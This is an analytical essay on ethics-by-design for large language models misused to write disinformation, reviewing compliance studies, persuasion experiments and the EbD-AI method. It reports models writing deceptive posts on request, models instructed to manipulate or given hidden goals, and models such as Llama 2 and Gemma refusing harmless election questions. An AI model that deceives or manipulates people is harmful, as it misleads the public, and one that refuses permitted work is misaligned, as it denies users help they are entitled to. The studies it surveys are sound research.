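# Ethics-by-design as a response to the misuse of large language models for disinformation

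## Disinformation, language models and the call for ethics-by-design

Ethics-by-design is an approach to building technology in which developers turn ethical values into requirements and work on them at every stage of development, as they already do with security or reliability. Some ethicists now want developers to apply it to large language models, the programs that write text in products such as ChatGPT. People can use these models to write disinformation, which is false or misleading content made or spread to deceive, and ethics-by-design is meant to make that harder from the outset.

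One such call comes from Vinay, Spitale and colleagues (2025), a group based mainly at the University of Zurich's institute of biomedical ethics. For *Emotional prompting amplifies disinformation generation in AI large language models*, they had four OpenAI models write 19,800 social media posts on eleven health and science topics, among them vaccine safety, climate change, evolution and the flat Earth. They always requested a deceptive post, in a polite, neutral or impolite tone, with one fixed wording for each tone. Two of the researchers independently fact-checked the posts, disagreed on fewer than 1 percent of them, and settled those by discussion.

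The table gives the share of posts scored as disinformation. The last column shows when OpenAI shut down each model, according to its *Deprecations* page.

| Model | Polite | Neutral | Impolite | Shut down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci-002 | 78% (79% in the abstract) | 67% | 59% | January 2024 |
| davinci-003 | 90% | 86% | 44% | January 2024 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 94% | 77% | 28% | September 2024 |
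| gpt-4 | 100% | 99% | 94% | June 2025 |

The newest of the four models complied almost every time, and its small drop under impolite requests could be due to chance (p = 0.32). Tone had a considerable effect on how often the other three complied. Vinay and colleagues speculate that the models learned the human habit of responding well to courtesy from their training data.

That finding should be treated with caution because the study used only one wording per tone, so it cannot separate the effect of politeness from that of the particular words. The effect also depended on the system message, a standing instruction that precedes the user's request. The researchers tried two such messages with the newer models, and under the one not shown in the table, gpt-3.5-turbo stayed between 94 and 96 percent whatever the tone. *No Universal Courtesy* (2026), a later study of 22,500 prompt-response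 pairs on ordinary questions, also found that the effect of tone varied. Polite wording improved the average answer by up to 11 percent, but not consistently across models or languages. That study measured the quality of answers, not whether models would write falsehoods, so it is only indirect evidence.

The headline rates also need careful reading. They describe older models that OpenAI has since shut down, so nobody can rerun the experiment, and newer models vary widely. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 newer models on claims from state-backed outlets, and the share of responses that neither preserved nor amplified the claim ranged from 9.3 to 91.0 percent. The scoring behind the headline rates was also strict. A post with several statements counted as disinformation if one of them was wrong. A post with a warning that the content was false still counted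 as fulfilling the request, on the reasoning that a malicious user can delete the warning. *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms* (Modi, Alex and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, did not count an answer that carried a clear disclaimer. Both choices are defensible, but the same answer would raise a model's rate in one study and lower it in the other.

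Finally, no reader saw the posts, so the study did not measure belief. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) lists four things a propagandist needs: someone has to build a model, the propagandist has to get access to it, the content has to reach people, and it has to affect them. The Zurich experiment covers what happens once a person has access, but it does not show whether the posts would have spread or persuaded anyone.

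### The call and its content

Vinay and colleagues stress the "critical need for ethics-by-design approaches" in their abstract, but the phrase does not appear in the body of the paper. In the discussion, they recommend stricter guardrails with better fact-checking, standard frameworks for the governance and design of AI, rigorous tests against emotionally worded requests, and public education. A developer cannot build public education into a model. The other recommendations are goals that do not specify who would do what, at which stage of the work, or how to tell whether it had succeeded.

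The paper also does not settle what the model should do. When a user openly asks for disinformation, the paper describes it as understandable for a model either to refuse or to comply without a warning, since the user knows what they are getting. A developer who took up the call for ethics-by-design would have to choose between these opposite responses.

Three of the four researchers had used the term before, with a different emphasis. In *The Dual Nature of AI in Information Dissemination*, Germani, Spitale and Biller-Andorno (2024) used it mainly to mean openness about training data. They urged companies to publish the datasets behind their models so that outsiders could look for falsehoods and bias, and added that such internal practice also needs regulation. This openness might well help with a model that repeats falsehoods by accident, but it is harder to see how it would hinder someone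 who asks for a falsehood on purpose. Germani and colleagues do link training data to deliberate misuse. They report that models had resisted requests for disinformation about vaccines and autism more than requests about climate change, probably because the training data held so much material debunking the vaccine claim. But this supports choosing training data carefully, and publishing the data would only let others check it.

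A more recent paper by two of the group, Germani and Spitale's *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering* (2026), comes closer to the problem of misuse. It divides responsibility for a model's output among developers, institutions, users and societies according to their influence. It holds developers responsible for building systems that are robust, honest about their limitations and resistant to manipulation, institutions for checking what they allow into consequential work, and users for how they frame a task. This division seems sensible, and it rules out the claim that the user alone is responsible for a lie. But "resistant to manipulation" describes a goal without giving a procedure for reaching it. Philip Brey and Brandt Dainow's EbD-AI method provides a detailed procedure for AI in general, though Vinay and colleagues do not draw on it.

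### Disinformation, misinformation and influence operations

Intent usually distinguishes disinformation from misinformation. The European Commission, on its page *online disinformation*, defines disinformation as false or misleading content spread to deceive or to secure economic or political gain, and misinformation as false or misleading content shared without harmful intent. A parent who forwards a false claim about a vaccine in good faith spreads misinformation, although the wording may be identical to that of the person who invented the claim to sell a rival remedy and so spread disinformation.

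Philosophers have tried to define disinformation more exactly. In *What Is Disinformation?*, Fallis (2015) argued that it is misleading information that has the function of misleading, so it is no accident when people come to believe something false. This definition excludes honest mistakes, such as the Chicago Tribune's headline announcing that Thomas Dewey had beaten Harry Truman in the presidential election. It also excludes satire, even when a credulous reader believes it. A deceptive post that fools nobody still counts, because it puts people at risk, and so do accurate statements used to create a false impression. Søe, an information scholar, reached a similar view while examining automatic detection, arguing that intention and misleadingness, rather than truth and falsity, separate disinformation from information.

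This makes safeguards difficult to write. Software can compare a claim with the evidence, at least for settled questions of fact, but the text does not contain the purpose behind the claim. EDMO, a European observatory of fact-checkers and researchers, examined the rules of the EU and of very large online platforms in *Defining Disinformation across EU and VLOP Policies* (2024). It acknowledges that telling intentional from inadvertent deception is in many cases difficult if not impossible, even though the posts in question have already been published. A safeguard has even less evidence of intent when someone makes a request to a language model, because nothing has been published yet.

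Modi and colleagues rightly attribute intent to the malicious actor who exploits the product, not to the model. So a request for a false post about vaccines may come from a propagandist, a teacher who wants examples for a class on spotting falsehoods, or researchers who need 19,800 such posts for an experiment. Vinay and colleagues define disinformation by intent in their introduction but score their posts on content alone. That is reasonable for their purpose, but they never meant the posts to deceive anyone.

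A developer therefore has to use unreliable substitutes for intent, such as whether the claim is false, what purpose the user gives, or what else the same account has asked for. A safeguard that reacts to every false claim will obstruct the teacher, and one that accepts any stated purpose will let through a propagandist who lies. EDMO describes the same trade-off for definitions, where broad ones risk stifling legitimate speech and narrow ones permit harmful deception.

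*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* defines an influence operation as an attempt to sway what a particular audience thinks by hidden or deceptive means, whether the message is true or false and whoever spreads it. Some aim to persuade, while others aim to rouse people who already agree or to distract an audience from an unwelcome story by filling its feeds with something else. Distraction does not require anyone to believe the posts, so the quality of each one matters little. The operator may be a foreign state, but governments also target their own citizens. In 2021 Twitter removed a campaign supporting the Tanzanian government that had used false copyright complaints against activists' accounts, a tactic that does not depend on persuading the public.

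Quelle and colleagues use a narrower definition, limited to coordinated activity by one state to influence opinion in another. In their examples, Russian operations have spread the false story that President Zelenskyy of Ukraine bought a former retreat of Hitler's. They have also promoted the claim that a Ukrainian victory is impossible, a prediction that nobody can yet show to be true or false. A model with flawless fact-checking would have grounds to reject the first claim but no clear grounds to reject the second. A rule against falsehood is therefore different from a rule against helping covert campaigns, and a developer could adopt either without the other.

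### How a language model is made and served

Where safeguards can be added depends on how language models are developed. A language model is a very large network of numbers, called weights or parameters, that computes which piece of text is likely to come next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 experts, divides model development into stages that often overlap.

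Developers first collect text from across the internet, remove duplicates and filter out some harmful material. They then pre-train the model by having it predict this text and adjusting its weights whenever its predictions are wrong. This takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and does not reliably refuse requests. Filtering the data is the earliest safeguard, but it seems weak against disinformation, since a model needs much of the same knowledge to rebut a false claim about vaccines as to write one.

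Post-training turns the base model into one that answers requests. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it on chosen examples, which can include refusals. In reinforcement learning, they reward desirable outputs and penalise undesirable ones, often based on human judgments of which answer is better. They alternate between training and testing until the model behaves as they want. Refusals come largely from this stage, as does much of the model's readiness to help.

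ChatGPT is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and content processing. The developer of such a system can add filters that block a harmful request before it reaches the model or a harmful answer before it reaches the user. The developer can also write a system prompt, the standing instruction that Vinay and colleagues varied, which users of a chat product normally never see. These additions can matter as much as the model. In a 2023 test of direct requests for health disinformation, which Modi and colleagues use as their baseline, Copilot rejected every request while ChatGPT fulfilled some, although both ran on GPT-4. The difference most likely came from what each company had added to the model, though the two products may also have run different versions of it.

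Many customers connect their own software to the model through an application programming interface (API) instead of using the chat product, and they usually write the system prompt themselves. Vinay and colleagues worked this way, so their rates apply to the models and not to ChatGPT as the public used it. An API gives the customer more freedom, but every request still passes through the developer's computers, so the developer can look for suspicious patterns across an account, close it, or update the safeguards after release.

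When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model privately, with their own system prompt or none. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the developer cannot recall such a model, that its safeguards are easier to remove, and that people can use it outside any monitored environment. The filters and account checks on the developer's own service do not apply to downloaded copies. These copies keep only what training has put into the weights, which the new owner can train again.

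## What ethics-by-design asks of a developer

Ethics-by-design grew out of privacy by design, the idea that engineers should protect personal data from the start of a project rather than at the end. Ann Cavoukian, then Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario, Canada, set it out in the mid-1990s with seven principles, according to Fordham University's *Privacy by Design*. An international conference of privacy commissioners endorsed it unanimously in 2010, according to *Data Protection by Design and by Default*, and the EU later legally required a version of it in Article 25 of its General Data Protection Regulation.

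Value-sensitive design has a wider scope. In *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, Friedman, Kahn and Borning describe it as a way to account for human values throughout the design of a technology. Designers examine which values are at stake and for whom, how people respond to the technology, and which technical features help or hinder those values. Brey (2009) connects this practice with the philosophical view that designs embed values. For example, an app that passes on its users' personal information without their consent violates their privacy however they use it. A language model is a less clear case, since the same false post can serve a propagandist or a teacher. The model's design affects how easily each of them can get the post, but what they do with it matters much more.

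Researchers began to extend the approach to AI in the late 2010s. According to Raper and Coeckelbergh (2022), developers without extensive training struggle to tell what an ethical standard means or what they would have to do to meet it. One answer they cite is "ethical by design", which Mulvenna and colleagues proposed in 2017. In *Towards an "Ethics by Design" Methodology for AI Research Projects*, d'Aquin, Troullinou and colleagues (2018) similarly argued that AI researchers' technical skills do not equip them to foresee ethical problems while planning a project. They used two research projects to work out some guiding principles for a method, but these were not yet a procedure that an engineer could follow.

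Politicians adopted the phrase "ethics by design" before a full procedure for it existed. In February 2019 the European Parliament voted by 572 to 54, with 45 abstentions, for a resolution on AI and robotics. According to its official summary, *Comprehensive European industrial policy on artificial intelligence and robotics*, any AI model in use should have ethics by design. Members also asked the European Commission to propose penalties for "perception manipulation", in which personalised content or news feeds distort people's view of reality and might affect an election. They treated manipulation as a practice to punish, separately from the design of models.

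Two EU-funded projects, SHERPA and SIENNA, then developed the procedure. SHERPA's *Ethics by Design* traces it to a worry that the EU might fund harmful AI because the researchers it paid lacked ethical awareness and guidance. *Multi-stakeholder Strategy and Practical Tools for Ethical AI and Robotics* (Resseguier, Brey and colleagues, 2021) reports that SIENNA had planned to write general principles, but the people it consulted advised against adding to the many that already existed and wanted practical instructions. The final version, *Ethics By Design and Ethics of Use Approaches for Artificial Intelligence* (Dainow and Brey, November 2021), adapted the method, now called EbD-AI, for applicants to Horizon Europe, the EU's research funding programme. The Commission requested the document, but it is not official EU guidance, and neither applicants nor companies that train language models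 with private money are obliged to follow it.

### Designing ethically and designing an ethical machine

The term has a second meaning. *Ethics by Design and Research Ethics for Artificial Intelligence* (Jansen, Henschke and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes bringing ethics into the development process, as EbD-AI does, from trying to build systems that themselves reason about ethics, which belongs to a field called machine ethics.

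*Ethics by Design* (Dignum, Baldoni and colleagues, 2018) uses the term for machine ethics. It discusses "artificial moral agents", systems that would evaluate the moral consequences of their options, choose accordingly and explain the choice in moral terms. It also describes alternatives in which the machine has no moral judgment, and either a human supervises it or engineers arrange its surroundings so that it cannot go wrong, as when a smart highway controls the cars on it. Dignum and colleagues expected moral machines to depend on general rules for some time, because AI could not judge complex ethical cases one by one. They insisted that the people who design, deploy or use the machine remain accountable.

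Language models have made the two meanings of ethics-by-design harder to separate. A developer can write principles in ordinary language and train a model to apply them to requests that nobody foresaw. The writing and training are developers' tasks, as in EbD-AI. But suppose a user asks for a false post about a vaccine and says it is for a lesson. Rules written in advance can't cover every such case, so the response depends on how the trained model weighs the stated purpose against the possible harm. This is close to the case-by-case judgment that Dignum and colleagues thought unattainable in 2018.

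A developer need not decide whether what the model does counts as moral reasoning. But even a well-written principle is no longer enough to predict how the model will behave, so the developer also has to test its answers. People remain responsible for those answers either way.

### The steps, values and tasks of EbD-AI

EbD-AI starts from a modest view of engineers. Few of them have training in ethical analysis, so its authors think it more effective to give them definite tasks than to ask them to philosophise. The method specifies what they must do and mostly leaves open how they do it, since that depends on the product and the organisation. It has five steps:

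1. Assessment: compare the system's objectives with six values, and reconsider the objectives if they violate one.
2. Instantiation: turn the values into requirements, meaning characteristics that this particular system should have.
3. Mapping: turn each requirement into actions, such as a formal check of the data for bias before anyone uses it.
4. Application: decide where each action belongs in the organisation's own way of working.
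5. Implementation: carry out the actions, which is most of the work.

The six values are human agency (including autonomy, dignity and freedom); privacy and data governance; fairness; the well-being of individuals, society and the environment; transparency; and accountability with human oversight. Their wording comes from an expert group that the European Commission set up.

To help with the fourth step, Dainow and Brey divide the development of any AI system into six phases with 63 tasks in all: specifying the objectives (2 tasks), specifying the requirements (5), making a high-level design (21), collecting and preparing data (6), building the system in detail (21), and testing it (8). Teams may repeat or rearrange the phases, and not every task applies to every system. Two thirds of the tasks fall in high-level design and detailed building. Only two fall in the first phase, when the team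 decides what the system is for, although that is when changing course is easiest.

Someone also needs the authority to enforce the requirements. In a small organisation this could be a part-time role for a senior developer, while a large one might have a department that reaches from the board down to compliance officers in each team. Dainow and Brey consider a system unfinished if it works but fails an ethical requirement. The team should treat the failure as seriously as a bug and fix it.

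Dainow and Brey illustrate the method with the requirement that users must know they are dealing with an AI, which follows from the value of transparency. When the team specifies requirements, it includes a way of informing users and a broader requirement that nobody should be able to mistake the interface or its output for a human. During high-level design, the team checks every planned feature for its potential to mislead and designs a notice, which it builds during detailed development. In the last phase, it tests whether the notice works and whether users have understood it. Dainow and Brey consider the second test necessary because some people do not know what "chatbot" means and could take a labelled chatbot for a person.

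### The same method applied to disinformation

The chatbot notice is an easy case because the developer controls it, the people at risk are the product's own users, and the team can ask some of them what they understood. With disinformation, the user is a propagandist who already knows that a machine wrote the false post. The people at risk are readers elsewhere, who may never use the product and whom the developer cannot easily question.

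EbD-AI nevertheless covers them under two requirements, human agency and well-being. Under human agency, nobody should design or use an AI system to deceive or manipulate people, and Dainow and Brey explicitly include people other than the users. Under well-being, a system should not harm public information or democratic processes, for example by amplifying fake news. Developers whose systems could serve media, communications or politics must assess and reduce this danger. Both requirements also apply to accurate but manipulative material, which a rule against false statements would miss.

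Dainow and Brey instruct developers always to consider intentional and accidental misuse at the very beginning, when they assess a system's objectives, and to change the objectives where that would help. If the potential for misuse is significant, developers should write a risk assessment that sets out the dangers, the design elements that would reduce them, and the procedures needed after release.

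The table applies tasks from Dainow and Brey's guidance to a language model that someone uses to write disinformation, a case they do not work through. The last column, which is inferred from Dainow and Brey's general demand for documentation, lists records that would let an outsider check whether the developer had done the work.

| Phase | Task | Evidence that the developer did it |
|---|---|---|
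| Objectives | Consider deliberate misuse, and change the objectives or assess the risk | A dated risk assessment that covers disinformation, with any uses the developer ruled out |
| Requirements | Assess the risks of unintended uses, plan how to reduce them, and name the people responsible | A written rule for requests for disinformation, and a named person in charge of it |
| High-level design | Assess the effect on public information and democratic processes; plan tests and a channel for reporting weaknesses | A list that matches each risk to a safeguard, a test plan, and a working contact point |
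| Data | Check whether the handling of data could breach a requirement | A record of which sources the developer removed or kept, and why |
| Detailed design | Protect data against tampering; reduce the risk that the system presents false information | Integrity checks, and test results from before and after each safeguard |
| Testing | Check the ethical requirements, act on outside reports, and try to predict consequences | Rates at which the model fulfils requests for disinformation and declines legitimate ones, with a log of failures and repairs |
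| After release | Monitor compliance against set targets and handle complaints | Regular figures on misuse, complaints and the changes that followed |

Some of these tasks apply only loosely to disinformation because Dainow and Brey wrote them to address other dangers. The task on false information applies more to a chatbot that misinforms its own user than to one that writes disinformation on request. The data-phase tasks help least because they mostly concern bias and personal data. The last row comes from a separate part of the guidance, on deployment and use.

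A larger weakness is that the method has no pass mark. A developer has to test the model, but none of the 63 tasks specifies how many requests for disinformation a model may fulfil before it fails. Two companies could complete every task, keep excellent records, and release models that behave very differently. The records would at least show what each company decided, who decided it and on what evidence. This is an advantage over a general call for ethics-by-design, which a company can endorse without producing anything to inspect.

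### Criticisms and replies

EbD-AI answers three criticisms, one of which is that it chooses the values in advance and so leaves developers little freedom. It replies that the choice was not a matter of personal taste, since international bodies such as the OECD and UNESCO have published similar lists, and that a team may add or remove values. However, it sets out tasks only for its own six values, so a team that adds a seventh must work out the tasks for that value itself.

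This reply deals well enough with the charge that the list is arbitrary, but agreement on a list does not settle what to do when its values conflict. Human agency includes freedom of speech and access to information, while well-being counts against spreading fake news. A model that declines every request for a slanted political post protects readers from some manipulation but also obstructs a campaigner with a legitimate argument to make. EbD-AI does not rank the values for such cases and leaves each organisation to decide what a value means for its product, so the procedure does not cover the hardest question about disinformation. Resseguier and colleagues acknowledge a related problem in SIENNA's own report, where one annex includes a warning that ethics based on principles can be too abstract to deal with deep social and political issues.

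Critics have also objected that the method leaves too little room for reflection and for discovering new problems. The reply to this objection is that some issues are routine and others are special. Routine issues, such as privacy and biased data, recur across projects, and a team can handle them through standard tasks without much deliberation. For special issues, the recommended approach is to assess the project early, preferably with an ethicist, and to consult the people the system will affect.

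Disinformation looks like a special issue on this account because a propagandist can reword a request or open a new account to get past a check, whereas biased data does not adapt. Safeguards that passed last year's test may fail this year, so the developer has to keep thinking about the problem after completing the tasks. The paper's reply is sound, but it means that much depends on the early assessment of disinformation and on the quality of the people who carry it out.

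The third criticism is that the method is cumbersome, since developers have to read about 30 pages, fit the phases to their own way of working and then carry out dozens of actions. The authors answer that nobody can deal seriously with ethics in a few hours, that a team has to learn the method only once, and that half a percent of a project lasting several person-years could still amount to weeks or months. That estimate is too generous, since half a percent of five person-years is about nine days. A large language model takes far more labour, and the same share would amount to months of work, so the reply is stronger for the companies that matter most here than for a small research team.

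None of this shows that the method works. Jansen and colleagues admitted in 2021 that ethics-by-design had seen little practical use, and they listed resistance among developers as one of the obstacles. The case for EbD-AI rests on the plausible idea that engineers are more likely to do something if their normal procedures require it. A comparison of similar projects with and without the method would be better evidence.

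### Does the method fit a general-purpose model?

A team using EbD-AI first defines its system's purpose, and later decisions depend on that purpose. Dainow and Brey mention a system that approves personal loans, which must be able to explain each decision because it affects individuals directly. A system that manages appointments affects people less, so it needs less transparency. A general-purpose language model has a less definite purpose. Its developer wants it to write whatever users may reasonably request, and a persuasive post about vaccines seems to qualify whether its claims are true or false.

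This weakens the assessment of objectives, when a team can still abandon a project. Dainow and Brey rule out objectives that are likely to damage social institutions, "for example, by supporting misinformation of the public". A service built to run fake accounts would fail, but a writing assistant passes because its aim is harmless. In the checklist that accompanies the guidance, developers must also confirm that their system has no potential to harm public information or democratic processes. No developer of a capable language model could honestly confirm that, but the form allows them to answer "no" and explain how they will reduce the risk. The assessment of a language model therefore depends almost entirely on that explanation rather than on the model's purpose.

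A developer could instead apply ethics-by-design to each product that uses the model. A tutoring app and a tool for drafting campaign letters have different purposes, so they could have different filters even if both run on the same model. But the model's training affects every product, so somebody still has to decide how the model as a whole should respond.

A better fix may be to write some misuses into the objectives. The developer would state at the start that the model should not, for example, help run covert campaigns, which would give the later phases a definite requirement to build and test against. This works only for misuses that the developer can foresee. Catapang (2026), in *Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future*, notes that large models can behave in ways that even their developers did not fully anticipate. The team would therefore have to revisit the objectives whenever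 testing revealed a new ability. EbD-AI permits this because its phases can repeat, but a company with a nearly finished model will be reluctant to reconsider what the model is for.

Catapang also proposes an alternative that follows the way developers make language models, from data collection through training and deployment to monitoring after release. At each stage the model has to pass three gates: one for measured performance and safety, one for legal and procedural requirements, and one for carbon emissions and water use. Developers set thresholds beforehand, and the results determine whether a model moves on or goes back to an earlier version. Catapang includes the use of generative models for disinformation campaigns among the risks of deployment.

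These gates would supply the pass mark that EbD-AI lacks, and automatic checks are harder to forget than a document. Developers would still have to judge where to set the threshold. Vinay and colleagues scored answers with warnings more strictly than Modi and colleagues did, so the same model could pass or fail a gate depending on whose scoring the developer used. Catapang's sequence starts with data, after the developer has decided to build the model. So far, Catapang has published only a plan for testing the gates, with the criteria for success fixed in advance, and does not claim that the gates outperform other methods.

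### Who should carry the duty

EbD-AI does not leave everything to designers. It treats the ethical use of a system as largely separate from its design, and Dainow and Brey give ethical use its own guidelines. Under these, an organisation that buys an AI system from another company is still responsible for whether that system meets the ethical requirements. It should prefer suppliers who practise ethics-by-design, make sure that users follow its policies, and encourage them to consult senior staff about doubtful cases. This is sensible advice for a hospital or a ministry, where the users are employees, but it is of little use against a propagandist whose senior staff may have ordered the disinformation campaign.

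The division between design and use is also less clear for a language model that runs on its developer's computers. The company that trains the model also serves it to the public and can watch for suspicious accounts, so it has duties under both sets of guidelines.

Germani and Spitale spread responsibility further, across developers, institutions, users and societies, though they deny that this dilutes it or makes everyone's share equal. In their example, a user asks a model to demonstrate, with references, that a medical treatment works, then presents the text as an objective summary of the evidence. The user remains responsible for framing the task deceptively. The developer shares responsibility if the model invents references or hides uncertainty, and so does an institution that lets the text into important work without checking it.

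This account of blame is convincing, but the person most to blame is not always the one best placed to prevent the harm. Germani and Spitale want users to avoid deceptive framing, but anyone who runs a disinformation campaign has already rejected that principle. Societies can pass laws, though these may not reach an operator abroad. Institutions can check what they publish, but a propagandist can bypass them. The developer is less to blame than the propagandist but can act before the text is generated.

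There are also good reasons to limit the developer's duty. A developer usually sees requests and accounts rather than the whole campaign, and has to guess the intent behind them. Strict safeguards give a private company considerable influence over which views people can get help expressing, and a determined operator may switch to another model.

EbD-AI claims only that considering a value during design makes the finished system more likely to respect it, and accepts that later use can override the effort. On this view, a developer has a duty to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable misuse, but a disinformation campaign that gets past them does not by itself prove negligence. Which precautions are reasonable depends partly on how much harm they can prevent, and therefore on how much the model adds to what a propagandist could have done without it.

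## Estimating how much a model adds to a disinformation campaign

A developer's first task is a risk assessment. For disinformation, the central quantity to assess is uplift, which is what a model adds to a malicious actor's results beyond what that actor could achieve without it. A thousand machine-written posts add little for a government that already employs hundreds of propagandists, if they would have written equally good ones, but much more for an amateur who could never have hired anyone. Because uplift depends on the user as well as the model, a developer cannot measure it just by counting how many harmful requests the model fulfils.

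Researchers who study biological and chemical weapons have gone furthest in measuring how much a model adds to what people can already do. They typically give one group a model and internet access, give a second group internet access alone, and compare the results. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists several such trials. In 2024 OpenAI tested 50 experts and 50 students and found that GPT-4 gave them at most a mild uplift, which could have been due to chance. A 2026 study of 57 novices doing biology tasks at a computer found that newer models made them about four times as accurate. The two studies used different tasks, but the gap between their results is a good reason to repeat an estimate for each new model.

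No ethics board would approve an equivalent trial for disinformation, which would have to give models to some propagandists, withhold them from others, and release both sets of lies on the public. In *IO Factory*, Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) instead simulate a social network of up to 100,000 AI agents, run it with and without a campaign, and measure how much further opinion moves towards the campaign's goal when the campaign is present. But this difference is the effect of the whole campaign. To isolate what the model adds, they would need a third run in which the operators work without a language model. They also state that their figures do not estimate real-world persuasion, since preset rules determine how each post changes an agent's opinion.

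### The stages of a campaign

Uplift is easier to estimate in parts. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* matches each of the propagandist's four needs with measures that could obstruct it. The table gives some of the paper's examples.

| Stage | Possible measures | Who would act |
|---|---|---|
| Building the model | Make models more sensitive to facts; control access to specialised chips | Developers, governments |
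| Getting access to it | Restrict how customers may use models; agree on norms for releasing them | Developers |
| Spreading the content | Identify machine-written text; require proof that a person is behind an account | Social media platforms, with developers' help |
| Forming beliefs | Teach media literacy; offer readers AI tools for checking claims | Schools and other institutions, developers |

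A developer directly controls only the first two stages. It can help a platform recognise suspicious text, but it cannot decide what the platform shows or what readers believe. This limits what any safeguard in the model can achieve. It also makes the estimate harder, because the developer knows most about the stages furthest from the harm.

### The quality of the text

Early experiments suggested that models could write false posts about as well as people. In 2023, Spitale and two other members of the Zurich group showed 697 people in five English-speaking countries true and false tweets, some written by GPT-3 and some by Twitter users. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants could not tell which tweets the model had written. They were slightly better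 at recognising false tweets written by people, scoring 0.92 against 0.89 for the model's. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small, and GPT-3 is now long out of date.

Williams and colleagues tested 13 models released between 2019 and 2024. They made 2,200 requests for parts of an imaginary British election campaign: news stories, account profiles, posts and replies. Half the requests involved false information about voting in particular towns, and the other half invented stories about members of Parliament. Only three models openly refused more than a tenth of the requests in either half, although the researchers did not try to get around refusals. Two of those three, Llama 2 and Gemma, also refused some harmless questions about elections. All three refused to write as a right-wing voter more often than as a left-wing one.

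The researchers then asked 2,340 people in Britain to judge whether a person or an AI had written each text. Each participant saw texts from one model mixed with an equal number of human texts. For nine of the 13 models, participants judged more than half of the model's texts to be human-written. The highest rates were 62 percent for Llama 3 and 59 percent for Gemini 1.0 Pro, and participants rated both models' texts as human more often than the human texts shown alongside them.

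These results do not show that the models outdid professional propagandists, since other researchers had written the human texts. The models also did worst where a foreign operator would most need help. On average, participants took 53 percent of the texts for human when the texts posed as a left-wing voter's complaints about a politician, but only 44 percent when the subject was the date of a local election in London. Newer models may well have closed that gap. A covert campaign needs text that passes for human, but such text may not change anyone's mind.

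### Persuasion

Some experiments have directly measured whether propaganda changes people's minds. *When Agents Persuade* (Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which 43.5 percent of people who read propaganda written by GPT-3 agreed with its thesis, compared with 24.4 percent of a control group. Machine-written propaganda can therefore persuade people. But comparing readers with a control group measures the propaganda's total effect, and the model's uplift is only the part of that effect that a human author could not have achieved.

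In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), later published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues studied what makes a model persuasive. They had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models, each instructed to argue for a given position, and measured how far people's agreement moved on a 100-point scale. Conversation was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. Tests of single posts, such as the Zurich experiment, may therefore understate how persuasive a model can be.

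The most effective instruction, to supply facts and evidence, moved opinion by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear most, never added more than one point. Additional training for persuasion had a larger effect, raising a small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a much larger commercial model. A propagandist with modest equipment could therefore get much of the benefit without a leading developer's cooperation.

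Greater persuasiveness came with lower accuracy. Fact-checking, mostly automated, found that 81 percent of the models' claims were accurate overall. But when the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on information, only 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The false claims do not seem to explain the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A rule against false statements might therefore do little to limit persuasion.

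A later set of experiments comes closer to measuring uplift because it compares AI with skilled people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited members of the public, the winners of a persuasion tournament, elite debaters and professional canvassers, and offered most of them large cash prizes. The AI models beat every group, including the untrained public by 8.2 points, the debaters by 4.6 and the canvassers by 5.9. The debaters then spent about eight hours studying the AI that had beaten them, but still trailed by 4.1 points.

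The AI's advantage disappeared when the researchers made it write at human length and speed. Its replies had averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while a human debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. The AI seems to win by making far more claims in the same conversation. Participants were also very poor at noticing which claims were false, since the share of inaccurate claims had almost no relation to whether they felt their partner had lied.

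Most of the effect had faded when the researchers contacted participants again after five to ten months. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI's remaining advantage was 1.5 points, among people who had been paid to take part and had typically chatted for 14 minutes. An effect that fades could still matter in the last days before a vote. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes a study in Nature in which about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her.

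A developer that wants to prevent manipulation but allow other kinds of persuasion has to distinguish between them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) defines manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, for example through false urgency or appeals to guilt. The Google DeepMind team ran nine experiments on Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. One group talked to a model explicitly instructed to manipulate, a second talked to a model that had a hidden goal but was told not to deceive, and a third read cards that argued for one side.

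In the discussions of public policy, 30.3 percent of the first model's replies contained a manipulative element, compared with 8.8 percent of the second's. Yet both models changed more minds than the cards, and neither did significantly better than the other. In the health experiments, people reversed their preferences more often with the model instructed to manipulate than in the other two conditions. Results in India differed from those in Britain and the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. A developer therefore cannot infer a model's effect on people from how manipulative its replies look, or assume that a result from one country holds in another.

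### Does it matter in practice?

The best-known sceptical argument is that although models write well, writing was never the main obstacle. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, point out that false content was already cheap and abundant, yet the average internet user consumed very little of it. A small group of highly active users consumes most of it, and they seek it out because they distrust institutions or are strongly partisan. More supply would not increase their number or give anyone more time to read. Better quality would also make little difference, since most people get their news from a few mainstream outlets. The appeal of false content would have to grow 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content to tip the balance towards false content. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* similarly argues that AI reduces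 the cost of creating misinformation but not the cost of distributing it.

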